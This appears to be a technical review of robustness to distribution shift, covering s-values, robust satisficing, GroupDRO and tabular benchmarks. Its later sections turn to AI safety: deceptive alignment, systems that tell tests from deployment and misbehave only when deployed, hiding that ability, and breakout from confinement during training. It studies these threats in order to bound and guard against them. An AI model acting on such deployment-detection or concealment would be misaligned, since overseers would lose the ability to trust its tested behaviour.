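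An s-value can also be calculated for each variable by letting only that variable's distribution change. Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets with the same fitted line and the same p-value of 0.002, illustrates this. In one data set, the points follow a curve that rises and then falls. Changing only the mix of $x$ values can flatten the fitted line, and the s-value is 0.63. In another, the points scatter around a straight line. No change in the mix of $x$ values removes that slope, so the s-value for $x$ is 0, but changing $x$ and $y$ together can remove it, and the overall s-value is 0.465.

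In a randomized trial of a job programme in the 1970s, the programme raised annual earnings by an estimated $820, with a standard error of $492. The estimate was sensitive to shifts in the participants' age, education and previous earnings. For example, the estimated effect was $1,637 in a subset that earlier researchers had selected because it had more complete earnings records, but −$848 among the remaining participants. Both estimates are noisy, and the negative one is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

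The s-values for single variables indicate what to measure in a new population before applying a finding there. Gupta and Rothenhäusler reweighted the old data to match the new population's average age, education and previous earnings, then re-estimated the effect. This gave smaller errors than using the old estimate unchanged. For regression coefficients, however, the search for the nearest shift can stop at a local optimum and miss a closer shift, which makes a finding look more stable than it is.

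### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, also start from an acceptable loss, but use it to choose a decision. The planner sets a target $\tau$ somewhat above the best average loss attainable on the data, perhaps 10% above. The method then finds the decision with the smallest $k\ge0$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}]-\tau\;\le\;k\,D(Q,\hat P_n)\qquad\text{for every distribution } Q.$$

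Long and colleagues call this smallest $k$ the *fragility*. It limits how fast the loss can rise above the target as Q moves away from the data. The bound applies at every distance, not only within a ball, though it grows with the distance. They mostly use the Wasserstein distance, because a KL version would give no bound for outcomes missing from the data.

Suppose heating controller A wastes €20 a day under P, and its worst case rises by €3 per degree of shift. Controller B wastes €23, and its worst case rises by €1 per degree. With a target of €21, only A qualifies. With a target of €24, both qualify and the planner gets B, whose waste is at most €24 plus €1 per degree. A planner who fixes a radius instead would choose A if the radius is below 1.5 degrees and B if it is above. Although a target seems easier to set than a radius, paying an extra €3 a day for B only makes sense if the planner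 thinks a shift of more than 1.5 degrees is reasonably likely.

The two approaches can lead to quite different plans. In an example from Long and colleagues, with numbers added here, ten shops each face a demand of between 0 and 10 units, and the forecast is zero. Stock costs 1 per unit in advance and 2 in an emergency. If the planner guards against every pattern of demand that totals at most 40 units, the best plan is to order nothing in advance, because the demand may not arise in the shops that hold the stock. This plan costs at most 80 within that set. With a cost target of 50, satisficing puts five units in every shop. Its worst cost within the set is slightly higher, at 90, but if every shop needs ten units, which is outside the set, it costs 150 instead of 200.

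The contrast is less sharp for Wasserstein balls. Li and colleagues credit Wang and others with showing that, when the objective is convex, a suitable radius and a suitable target can produce the same decision. The practical difference then depends on whether people choose the radius or the target better. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites studies on well-known data sets in which satisficing generally did better when cross-validation set both the target and the radius. Cross-validation uses only data from P, so those studies mainly show protection against sampling error.

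Li and colleagues compared the methods under actual shifts and found that the better choice depends on what the planner knows. If the planner knows the size of the shift but not its direction, their bounds favour the fixed radius, which can use the size directly. In this case, satisficing did worse overall in their simulated two-product shop than ignoring shift altogether. If the planner knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size, satisficing can do better because it still limits the growth of the loss beyond the expected distance. But it deteriorated quickly when demand rose mainly for the product with cheaper shortages and the planner assumed a large shift.

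### Whether 0.31 nats is a lot

Namkoong and colleagues compare their approach with research on smoking. Observational studies could not rule out an unmeasured cause, such as a hormone that made people both smoke and develop lung cancer. But researchers could use sensitivity analysis to work out how strong such a *confounder* would have to be to explain the link. If smokers develop lung cancer at nine times the rate of non-smokers, a hormone could explain the whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. By their account, people believed that smoking causes cancer because the confounding needed to overturn the finding was unrealistic.

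That argument worked because a doctor can judge whether a hormone is likely to be nine times as common in smokers. A break point of 0.31 nats is reassuring only to someone who can judge whether 0.31 nats is a large shift, so one still has to know which shifts are plausible. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability. A break point of 0.31 nats corresponds to an s-value of 0.74, so the exponential system would count as unstable. But they add that such a cut-off should generally depend on the shift people expect, and choosing a radius requires the same knowledge.

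The number does have an exact meaning in sampling. The chance that ten independent cases from P average 2 or more is at most $e^{-10\times0.307}$, or about 5%. This bound describes chance variation while P stays fixed, so it doesn't measure how likely P is to change.

The nearest breaking distribution is more informative, since a manager may well know whether costs could double. However, the nearest breaking shift need not be the most likely one. Adding a flat fee of 1 to every case also raises the average cost to 2. This may be much more likely than a doubling of every cost, even though the resulting distribution is 1 nat from P, more than three times as far away.

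*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) measures distance on a more familiar scale, the error of a forecast. The fragility then limits how far the cost can exceed the target for each unit of forecast error. Past forecasts show how large these errors usually are, but they are a guide to future errors only while forecasts stay about as accurate.

Namkoong and colleagues have a better reply, that one can compare two designs without judging how large a nat is. If one design has the higher break point at every threshold that matters, it is safer against the worst shifts of any given size. LightGBM had the lowest break point of the three models at every error rate they plotted, from 28% to 50%, so the analyst could have rejected it in 2015 without predicting anything about 2018.

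This reply helps someone choose between systems, but not decide whether any of them is safe enough to use. The ranking can also mislead, because each design has its own nearest breaking shift and the shift that actually occurs may be different. Namkoong and colleagues suggest that this may be why logistic regression failed to outperform the random forest. Even with only ten variables free to shift, they say, the measure may have been too conservative for such a fine comparison. They recommend using knowledge of the application to restrict the shifts further.

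## The view that the set must follow how shifts actually happen

Some researchers would build the set from such knowledge instead of using a ball. A ball contains every shift up to a given size, so its certificate must allow for many that will never occur, and it can still exclude larger shifts that do. Suppose tourists make up 10% of a seaside hospital's patients in winter and 30% in summer. A KL ball needs a radius of about 0.15 nats to contain this shift. If a diagnostic system fails on 1% of tourists and 1% of residents, its failure rate stays at 1% all summer, but the certificate over the ball is about 10%, because the ball also allows the mix of patients within each group to change. An August in which 60% of the patients are tourists lies well outside the ball, although the system would still fail on only 1% of patients.

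Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, says that any assumption about shift must be approximately true of real problems and strong enough for an algorithm to benefit from it. Critics of the ball think it often fails the second requirement. Li and colleagues make the related point that real shifts often do not run in the worst-case direction, so a developer who trains on the whole ball sacrifices performance to protect against changes that do not happen.

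### Robust training that changes nothing

The main argument for this view is a theorem about classifiers by Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* As the 1% example showed, the highest failure rate in an f-divergence ball depends only on the radius and the failure rate under P. It rises with the failure rate under P until it reaches 100%. Ranking classifiers by their worst case therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their ordinary error, so the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk is also the one with the lowest ordinary error, which ordinary training already aims to find. The only exception is a ball so large that the worst case is 100% even for the best classifier, in which case all classifiers tie.

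An example with two groups of patients shows what goes wrong. The majority makes up 90% of P and the minority 10%.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in the majority | 2% | 7% |
| Failure rate in the minority | 40% | 10% |
| Failure rate under P | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Worst case, chi-square ball of radius 0.1 | 13.2% | 15.5% |
| Worst case, same radius, only the group proportions change | 9.4% | 7.6% |

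Most people who expect the minority to grow would choose B, but A has the better worst case over the ball. In the ball, the adversary picks out the patients whom A misdiagnoses, in both groups, and makes them 2.3 times as common. No ordinary change in the hospital's patients would do that. If the adversary can change only the group proportions, the same radius lets it raise the minority's share from 10% to 19.5%, and B then has the better worst case. Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately.

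Developers rarely train on the 0–1 loss, because it jumps. They use a smoother stand-in, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correct answer and grows with the model's confidence. Under the strong assumptions of unlimited data and no restriction on the form of the classifier, Hu and colleagues prove that robust training with the usual stand-ins has a solution that makes the same predictions as the best classifier for P. For finite data and restricted models with two classes, they prove that any solution of robust training is also a solution of ordinary training with a *steeper* loss, one that responds more strongly to cases the model gets badly wrong.

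With a KL ball and $\lambda=1$, for example, the exponential tilt weights each case by $e^{\ell}=1+e^{-m}$, so a case with a margin of −5 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a margin of 5. Cases with such bad margins are often mislabelled, so the robust classifier can become more sensitive to errors in the data without being better prepared for shift.

The theorem doesn't affect certification. It also doesn't cover Wasserstein balls, where the worst case depends on how far the successes are from the failures, or regression, where the developer can train on the same loss that matters in use.

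### Groups that grow and shrink

Hu and colleagues propose letting only the proportions of known groups change, within an f-divergence ball, while the distribution within each group stays fixed. The user supplies the groups, which might be the classes themselves or finer categories such as strains of flu. They might also be the times and places of collection, because cases collected together may become more or less common together.

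They tested this on eight data sets, using linear models and a KL radius of 0.5. Each cell below gives the error on unshifted test data, followed by the highest error when the class proportions change within that radius.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Training on the full ball | Training on class proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 15.3%, 30.4% | 15.4%, 30.4% | 18.7%, 19.1% |
| Letter (printed capitals) | 14.3%, 36.6% | 15.2%, 34.7% | 19.3%, 22.5% |
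| Satimage (satellite pictures) | 25.2%, 39.5% | 30.8%, 47.9% | 32.2%, 39.6% |

Training on the full ball was usually no better than ordinary training on either measure. Training on class proportions greatly reduced the worst-case error on most data sets but caused more errors when nothing shifted. On the satellite pictures, it caused more of these errors without reducing the worst-case error. The test used the same set and radius as the training, so it shows that the method works under the assumed shift but gives no evidence that real shifts take that form.

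*GroupDRO*, a method that Sagawa and others published in 2020, drops the radius and admits every mixture of the groups. A mixture's average loss is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so the worst mixture consists of a single group, and training minimizes the highest group loss. In the example, that loss is 40% for A and 10% for B. The guarantee's condition is also easier to discuss than a distance in nats, because a doctor can say whether next year's elderly patients will resemble this year's, even if nobody knows how many will come.

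GroupDRO has a weakness with large neural networks, which can fit every training case and so bring every group's training loss close to zero. The method then has little left to improve, even if the network does badly on new cases from the smallest group. The title of the 2020 paper therefore refers to the importance of *regularization*, which limits how closely a model may fit its data.

Often nobody has recorded the groups. An analyst can then try to protect every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of P, in the spirit of a 2021 paper by Duchi and Namkoong on uniform performance. Restricting P to such a subpopulation multiplies the probability of any case by at most $1/\alpha$. The worst subpopulation is therefore the share $\alpha$ of cases with the highest losses, and its average loss is called the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. A bound on the CVaR also bounds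 the average loss of any minority group at least that large, even if nobody has identified the group.

However, choosing a classifier by its worst subpopulation has the same defect as choosing one with the ball. With $\alpha=10\%$, A fails on 58% of its worst subpopulation and B on 73%, so A again ranks ahead of B. Both rates are ten times the ordinary ones because the adversary fills the subpopulation with as many of the classifier's mistakes as possible, whichever group they come from.

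### Shifts in inputs, in selected variables and in causes

Another way to restrict the adversary is to let him change the mix of inputs but not the relation between input and label, an assumption known as *covariate shift*. This helps less than it seems to, because if each input has only one possible label, the input alone determines whether the classifier gets it wrong, and the adversary can still give more weight to the misclassified inputs. Letting only a few variables shift, as in the health survey of the previous section, restricts him more.

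Causal sets let some mechanisms change by any amount and hold others fixed. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to a portable scanner. A classifier may learn to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. A causal set includes every rule for assigning patients to scanners, even one that sends only healthy patients to the portable scanner, but it keeps the appearance of a diseased lung the same. A classifier that relies on the scanner does very badly under some of these rules, while one that relies on the lung's appearance does well under all of them.

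Methods such as *invariant risk minimization*, which Arjovsky discusses at length, are used to find stable relations by comparing several training environments. Here the environments would be hospitals with different assignment rules. If every hospital in the data follows the same rule, the comparison cannot show which relations are stable, and knowledge of the mechanism has to come from another source.

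### What changes in real data

The assumption that only the inputs shift is a poor one for many tabular datasets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied census and traffic data, mostly by training a model in one US state or city and using it in another. They measured how much of each loss in accuracy came from a change in the mix of inputs and how much came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the changed relation accounted for over half of the loss.

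One of their models predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its accuracy fell from 81.7% in California to 71.4% in Puerto Rico, and the changed relation between people's attributes and their income accounted for 89% of the fall. Two people with the same job, hours and education can have different incomes in the two places. When the researchers added the census answer about how well a person speaks English, the fall shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and they could not have discovered that this variable was missing by choosing a different radius for the set.

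Images are different, because people label a picture in much the same way wherever it comes from. Liu and colleagues therefore think that large changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes are less likely for images. So a structure that is right for one kind of data can be wrong for another. A ball around the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes at least allows both the inputs and their relation to outcomes to change.

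### How robust training fares

Robust training has a mixed record on these shifts. Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, with 200 settings of each, on seven shifts. The ranking of the algorithms changed from shift to shift. DRO methods were sensitive to their settings and varied a great deal in performance. Boosted decision trees, which make no allowance for shift, were competitive, though they also lost much of their accuracy. The researchers found that a small amount of validation data from the new place helped considerably. (A journal version of the study appeared in 2026 with Wang as first author, so the two are not independent findings.)

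Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a separate benchmark, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which evaluated 19 methods on 15 tasks from medicine, finance, education and public policy. They kept only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models performed significantly differently after the shift. Accuracy fell by between 1.25 points, for predicting incomes in another region, and 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at other schools would answer their next question correctly. The robust methods they tested included chi-square balls, CVaR and GroupDRO.

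No method consistently beat the ordinary baselines. The robust methods could narrow the gap between accuracy before and after the shift, but doing so lowered accuracy before it. A model with a narrower gap can still be worse. For example, a model that falls from 80% to 74% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 75%, but it is less accurate both before and after the shift.

This result is evidence against structured sets as well as balls. The 19 methods also included invariant risk minimization and methods designed for changes in how common each outcome is, and neither kind was consistently best. Methods that compare environments could not run on 5 of the 15 tasks because the training data for those tasks came from a single environment. In defence of DRO, all its versions in the benchmark trained plain neural networks, so comparing them with boosted trees is partly a comparison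 between kinds of model.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether accuracy under P predicts accuracy under Q. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. Liu and colleagues looked at each shift separately. Accuracy in the old place explained 75% and 84% of the variation in accuracy in the new place for the two shifts dominated by changes in the inputs, but only 4% to 51% for the six dominated by a new relation. Pooling the tasks probably explains part of the difference, since an easy task tends to be easy both before and after a shift. Choosing the most accurate model under P may work well when mainly the inputs change, but accuracy under P can be almost useless as a guide when the relation changes.

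A developer can collect a few cases from the new place instead of guessing the structure of a shift. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 7,650 shifts from one US state to another across three prediction tasks. They wrote each record out as sentences, used a language model to turn it into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They compared this method with others, including five kinds of DRO. When they adjusted the network on 32 labelled cases from the new state, their method performed best in 86%, 86% and 56% of the shifts on the three tasks, counting only shifts with a clear winner.

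For incomes, most of this advantage came from the new representation, since the figure was already 85% before the adjustment. The adjustment mattered more where the shift was severe. In predicting public health insurance, it added 1.2 points on average over all moves, but 5.4 points on the 500 worst. Zeng and colleagues also remark that earlier work found DRO ineffective on real tabular shifts, but the study they cite, by Liu and colleagues, shares two authors with theirs.

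### A case where robust training wins

Robust training did much better in an October 2026 study of *tabular foundation models*, which learn from many other tables in advance. Such a model handles a new case by comparing it with labelled examples and giving more weight to those it finds relevant. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) found that a leading model, TabPFN-3, often compares members of small groups with the wrong examples. In a simulation with two groups of 45% each and two of 5% each, the model gave only 23% of the weight for the typical minority case to examples from that case's own group.

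The method clusters the training cases within each class, treats the clusters as groups, and minimizes the loss of the worst group. Training adjusts only the 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model, that govern how it weights the examples. In the simulation, the minority's share of weight from its own group rose to 56%. On five public data sets, average accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6% in the worst group and from 73.8% to 79.3% over all groups. Ordinary training of the same parameters left the worst group at 47.3%, so the gain came from the robust objective. An older method that also combines clusters with GroupDRO reached 62.9%.

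The test conditions suited the method, because Kim and colleagues formed the test groups by pairing a yes-or-no attribute with the outcome, and the method forms its clusters separately for each outcome. Some of the gain may therefore come just from giving the rare outcome as much weight as the common one. On census incomes the gain was smaller, from 66.8% to 71.1% on average over three states. In Massachusetts, where the original model had treated the groups most evenly, accuracy in the worst group fell from 77.0% to 70.9%.

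The method assumes that the same groups return in new proportions, which is doubtful when a model trained in one state is used in another. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 64.2% to 68.3% on average over three such transfers, though it fell in one. A second version, which also allows for changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, reached 71.9%. Training on a well-chosen set can evidently help with distributions outside that set, but the certificate does not cover them.

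### What the structure leaves out

All these sets are based on knowledge of past changes, such as shifts in the share of elderly patients or differences between hospitals' scanners, so a new kind of change falls outside them. GroupDRO allows any mixture of the recorded groups but gives no probability to an unrecorded group. A total variation ball of radius 0.05 is cruder, but it allows up to 5% of cases to be of any kind.

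An analyst can combine the two. If every mixture of the known groups is possible and at most 5% of cases are of a new kind, the failure rate of classifier B is at most 10% plus 5 points, or 15%. Knowledge of past shifts justifies the 10% but cannot justify the 5%, so an analyst who wants protection against new kinds of case must still declare a radius.

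## The view that no ball around the training data contains the dangerous change

Some AI safety researchers doubt that any declared radius could cover the change they fear most, which is the move from testing to deployment of a system capable of enormous harm. A developer can test such a system only where its mistakes are survivable, and then uses it where they may not be. More data or a better choice of distance would not remove that difference.

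*AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that developers have to train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to act as its makers intend while it is still too weak to be a threat. Developers usually train a system by running it, grading its outputs and adjusting it. They cannot do this with outputs that would kill or deceive the graders, so the system's good behaviour has to carry over from training to conditions where it is strong enough to be dangerous.

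Yudkowsky's other reason is that the tasks that would justify building such a system, such as designing new nanotechnology, are too expensive to rehearse a million times. To be useful, the system must therefore have abilities that extend far beyond its training, and its alignment must extend just as far. This is a difficulty for the view that the radius is a condition of use. A hospital can treat its certificate as void when it buys a new scanner, but a developer can't easily restrict a system to familiar tasks when it sells the system to do new ones. Yudkowsky adds that one developer's restraint would not help for long, because others would soon build something stronger.

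Yudkowsky also treats higher intelligence as itself a drastic shift, because it gives a system options that a weaker one lacks. A system that cannot deceive its developers gives them no examples of deception to correct. He argues that provoking such problems early, in the laboratory, works only if developers foresee them, reproduce them in the right form and find fixes that still work on the stronger system.

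He expects that people would learn which ideas work if they had a century and unlimited retries, so he does not call the task impossible. But nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. Such failures are also a problem for certificates that bound an average. A 1% failure rate is excellent for sorting photographs, but if each failure is fatal, a hundred independent cases at that rate carry about a 63% chance of disaster.

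The essay argues that the gap is large but does not measure it. A developer who raises capability in small steps might be able to test each system under conditions close to those it will face. Some researchers compare this with animal breeding. If careful breeders had selected humans for friendliness over many generations, humans might well have stayed friendly even after becoming far more capable than they were when the breeding began. Yudkowsky's argument requires that some dangerous behaviour appear so suddenly that there is no sign of it at the previous step.

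### Telling a test from deployment

Researchers who evaluate AI systems call the change from survivable to unsurvivable mistakes the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. They can make tests more realistic by simulating a workplace, replaying past conversations or imitating the replies of software tools. But a test in which the system can do serious harm is already a deployment, and if the test prevents serious harm, the system may be able to notice that.

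*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) describes *deceptive alignment*, in which a system has a goal of its own and behaves well in training to avoid being modified. According to the paper, a small shift would do little harm to the systems of its day, as long as the differences were small in the respects that matter for the task. But an advanced deceptive system might look for very subtle differences to work out when it is no longer at risk of modification and can stop behaving well. One such clue would be a good opportunity to act against its programmers, and a safe test has to leave that out.

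The argument becomes exact with total variation distance. Suppose an observer sees one case, which comes from P or Q with equal probability, and has to guess which. Any rule for guessing amounts to a set $A$ of cases for which the observer says "deployment". Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\,Q(A)+\tfrac12\,\big(1-P(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big).$$

The best rule makes $Q(A)-P(A)$ as large as possible, and that maximum is the total variation distance. Hence

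$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,P)=2\times\text{best accuracy}-1.$$

If a system can tell tests from deployment with 95% accuracy, the distance between P and Q is at least 0.90. For the system that fails on 1% of cases under P, the certified upper bound on the failure rate over a ball that contains Q is then at least 91%.

| Accuracy at even odds | Total variation distance, at least | Certificate, at least |
|---|---|---|
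| 50% | 0 | 1% |
| 55% | 0.10 | 11% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 51% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 91% |
| 99.5% | 0.99 | 100% |

Other f-divergences also give weak certificates. Suppose the system mistakes 5% of tests for deployment and 5% of deployment cases for tests. By the data-processing inequality, a KL ball needs a radius of at least 2.65 nats to contain Q, and its certificate is then at least 71%. A chi-square ball needs a radius of at least 17, which gives a certificate of at least 42%. These figures are lower bounds because Q may also differ from P in ways the system misses.

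The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can be tiny even when their total variation distance is 1, as when a date stamp appears on every deployment photograph and on no test photograph. If a classifier fails whenever it sees the stamp, the inputs it fails on are very close to inputs it handles correctly, and a correct Wasserstein certificate would put its worst-case failure rate close to 100%. The calculation could therefore in principle expose a system that behaves badly on a small signal, but it would require the kind of search that Sinha and his co-authors proved NP-hard. Many differences between a test and a deployment, such as access to a real bank account, are also not small edits to an input.

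### Differences that do not affect behaviour

The main reply is that a system may behave the same way on two distributions even if it can tell them apart. If the classifier ignores the date stamp, it fails on 1% of pictures before and after the change, even though the total variation distance is 1. Most differences between training and use are harmless in this way. The 91% is the worst failure rate that the distance allows, and is no reason to expect a rate that high. Some researchers therefore prefer distances measured on scores instead of inputs.

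The reply is correct about the classifier, but it assumes that the system does not act on the difference. Two systems could both fail on 1% of test cases and both recognize deployment with 95% accuracy, where the first makes no use of this ability and the second misbehaves whenever it classifies a case as deployment. A certificate computed from the test losses and the distance must be the same for both. The 91% bound is far too pessimistic for the first system and about right for the second. No number of further tests from P can distinguish them.

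A limit on the system's ability to recognize deployment would also limit how much more often it could misbehave there than in tests. This is because an observer could use misbehaviour to tell the two apart, by guessing "deployment" whenever the system misbehaves. If someone could show that no rule the system could carry out is more than 52% accurate at telling them apart, the rate of misbehaviour could rise by at most 4 percentage points, for example from 1% to 5%. This bound holds even if a better-informed observer could separate P and Q perfectly. It covers the system's actions but not their consequences, because the same payment order can be harmless in a simulation and ruinous outside it.

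Establishing the 52% is hard because a developer has no cases from the real deployment until the system is in use. The developer could instead build two safe environments, present one as a deployment, and check whether the system behaves differently there, but a clever system could recognize that both are tests.

The developer might argue instead that the two artificial environments are easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment, and then show that the system fails even at the easier task. That argument requires knowing which clues a real deployment contains, and the developer might overlook even an obvious one, such as a date next year when no test case has one. Methods that search the system's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test have a similar problem, because someone has to check them against deployment data. The system might also hide its ability to tell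 the environments apart. For systems of roughly human ability or below, one partial solution is to have people look for the clues and use their success to estimate the best the system could do.

Low accuracy doesn't rule out danger either. Suppose that 1% of deployment cases contain unmistakable proof that they are real and the rest look exactly like tests. The best possible accuracy at telling deployment from tests is then only 50.5%, and the total variation distance is 0.01, so the certificate is 2%. The certificate is valid, but a system that handles a million cases a day would have 10,000 daily chances to act without any risk of being in a test. If the harm in such a case could be a thousand times that of an ordinary failure, the average harm per case could rise by as much as ten ordinary failures' worth. A small ball contains the dangerous change here, but the certificate is still not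 reassuring, because a rare failure can do so much harm.

The evidence that a system has been deployed also doesn't have to be there on the first day. The system could wait until it has seen enough effects of its own use to be sure. The first deployment case may then look like the last test, while later cases look less and less like it.

### Whether "shift" describes a system that becomes more capable

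Some researchers who share these worries think that distribution shift is the wrong way to describe them. David Krueger, writing as capybaralet in *capybaralet's shortform*, complains that people habitually treat a system's hidden goals as a problem of unfamiliar inputs. He accepts that this is true by definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but thinks it leaves out what may be the most important threat, a system that knows how to appear aligned and covertly pursues its own objective during training, on the training distribution itself.

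A commenter answered that the betrayal still results from a shift between a situation where the system cannot break out of its confinement and one where it can. Krueger replied that he meant a breakout during training, where the only changes would be that the system gets smarter and perhaps quietly influences its surroundings. He granted that the distribution shifts once the system acts on its plan, but said that the system causes this shift itself, without the developers ever deciding to deploy anything.

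In a separate discussion, Daniel Dewey defended the opposite position against a critic who described a model that stays in one environment and grows more intelligent until it realizes that it could turn on its developers. The critic also pointed to humans, whose dangerous skills evolved in their ancestral environment and only later led them to change their surroundings. On this account, the shift is a consequence of the danger, and citing a shift explains little because everything shifts all the time.

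Dewey thought both examples fitted his scheme. In his view, when a system behaves harmfully in use, usually either it already behaved that way in training and nobody recognized the harm, or nobody trained it on similar enough situations. He saw no reason to expect a later version to behave well because an earlier one had, and called relying on that sloppy. The critic objected that this definition counts almost any catastrophe as a shift, because no catastrophe happened in training. The critic compared it to saying that humans became dangerous because they moved to new places, which is true but leaves out the cause, their intelligence.

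In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from Berkeley, Benjamin Plaut defends the term on practical grounds. He argues that researchers can test whether good behaviour carries over from supervised to unsupervised situations, but they cannot observe a system's true goal, and the system may not have a coherent one. He regards the change from supervision to no supervision as the shift that activates deceptive alignment, and offers this description as a complement to explanations based on the system's goals.

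The two sides define a case differently. Suppose a developer keeps the same prompts but continues training, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 30%. If a case consists only of the prompt, Q equals P and the distance between them is zero. No ball of prompt distributions can represent this change, because the loss on each prompt depends on which system handles it, and only the loss has changed. If a case also includes the system's answer and its result, the total variation distance is at least 0.29, the difference between the two failure rates.

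Critics of the word "shift" are therefore right that no ball of inputs around the training data contains the dangerous change. As Dewey says, one can still describe the change as a shift in a richer distribution, but the developer cannot use that description to bound the distance in advance, because it depends on what the new system does.

Krueger's breakout also calls into question where the ball is centred. A developer may intend every test to run in a closed environment, but if a gap in the confinement lets the system reach real computers, the actual test distribution includes access to them, and the test itself can do harm. A certificate centred on the intended distribution then describes conditions that never existed, regardless of how far deployment lies from them.

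### A model of the world

Other guarantees don't use a radius. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed an approach called *guaranteed safe AI*. It needs a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

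The guarantee is still conditional, because it bounds the probability of an unacceptable effect only if the world behaves as the model describes. The advantage over a ball is that a good model can describe situations that nobody has observed. The equations for heat loss apply to a building at −30 degrees even if the records contain no such day, so a proof about the heating controller can cover temperatures far from P.

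For a system that writes software or talks to people, the model would have to describe flaws that no one has found yet and how users respond to persuasion, which is far harder than modeling heat loss. The model can use a range of values where the facts are uncertain, but somebody must decide how wide to make it, and too narrow a range is as bad as too small a radius. The specification must also include every kind of harm that matters, since the proof covers no others.

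### A bound on harm at run time

In 2025, Bengio and others proposed a method that checks each action just before the system takes it. The method starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works, each with a prior probability. As observations arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted them well and lowers that of the others. Nobody knows which hypothesis is true, so the method looks for a pessimistic one that is still plausible, and blocks the action if harm would be too likely under that hypothesis.

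The difficulty is that unlucky observations could make the true hypothesis, $h^*$, look implausible. A short argument limits how far this can go. Let $\pi_0(h)$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis, $\pi_t(h)$ its probability after the observations $D_t$, and $p_h(D_t)$ the probability that it gave to those observations. Bayes' rule implies

$$\frac{1}{\pi_t(h^*)}=\sum_h\frac{\pi_0(h)}{\pi_0(h^*)}\cdot\frac{p_h(D_t)}{p_{h^*}(D_t)}.$$

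If $h^*$ is true, the last ratio never rises on average from one observation to the next, whichever $h$ it refers to. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then limits the chance that the whole sum ever becomes large. With probability at least $1-\delta$, at every moment,

$$\pi_t(h^*)\ge\delta\,\pi_0(h^*).$$

If the true hypothesis had a prior probability of at least 1% and $\delta$ is 5%, its probability never falls below 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The guardrail can therefore ignore every hypothesis below that level. The highest probability of harm predicted by any remaining hypothesis is an upper bound on the true probability of harm, with 95% confidence over the whole period of use.

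A shift does not invalidate the argument as long as the true hypothesis allows for it, because the observations need not be independent or come from an unchanging distribution. Instead of a radius, the argument assumes that the list contains the true hypothesis and that somebody can state a minimum for that hypothesis's prior probability. If the true hypothesis is missing, there is no guarantee. A longer list is less likely to omit it, but leaves less prior probability for each hypothesis, which lowers the threshold and lets more far-fetched hypotheses block useful actions. Somebody also has to define harm, and the probabilities would be very hard to compute for a realistic list.

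### Recognizing unfamiliar cases

Plaut accepts that shift is inevitable and proposes that a system should recognize unfamiliar cases and act cautiously in them. His example is a robot that learns to make coffee on an otherwise empty worktop and then, in use, finds a vase in the way. The robot can't determine from its training data whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, however cleverly it uses them, so it should ask.

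Plaut and his collaborators study an agent that asks a *mentor* to demonstrate the right action whenever its situation is too far from everything it has experienced. They prove that the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps, and so does the number of questions. If the number of questions grew as the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million. The result holds even when one mistake can be irreparable. The main assumption, *local generalization*, is that what the agent knows about one situation carries over to similar ones, less reliably as the similarity falls. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

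A second theorem does not need the mentor. On each step the agent either acts or falls back on an option with a reward of zero, such as doing nothing. The reward for acting is positive in familiar situations, and a Lipschitz constant limits how fast it can change with distance. If the reward is 1 in a fully familiar situation and changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, it cannot be negative within a distance of 2 from that situation. The agent explores outwards from what it knows and abstains when a situation is too unfamiliar.

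This uses the same kind of slope as the Wasserstein certificate, but applies it to one case at a time. Q doesn't have to lie near P, because the agent checks each case as it comes. If most cases are far away, the agent is safe but mostly idle. The theorem also assumes that cases are drawn independently from one distribution and that the fallback is safe. If the fallback is to do nothing, the second assumption holds for a coffee robot but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

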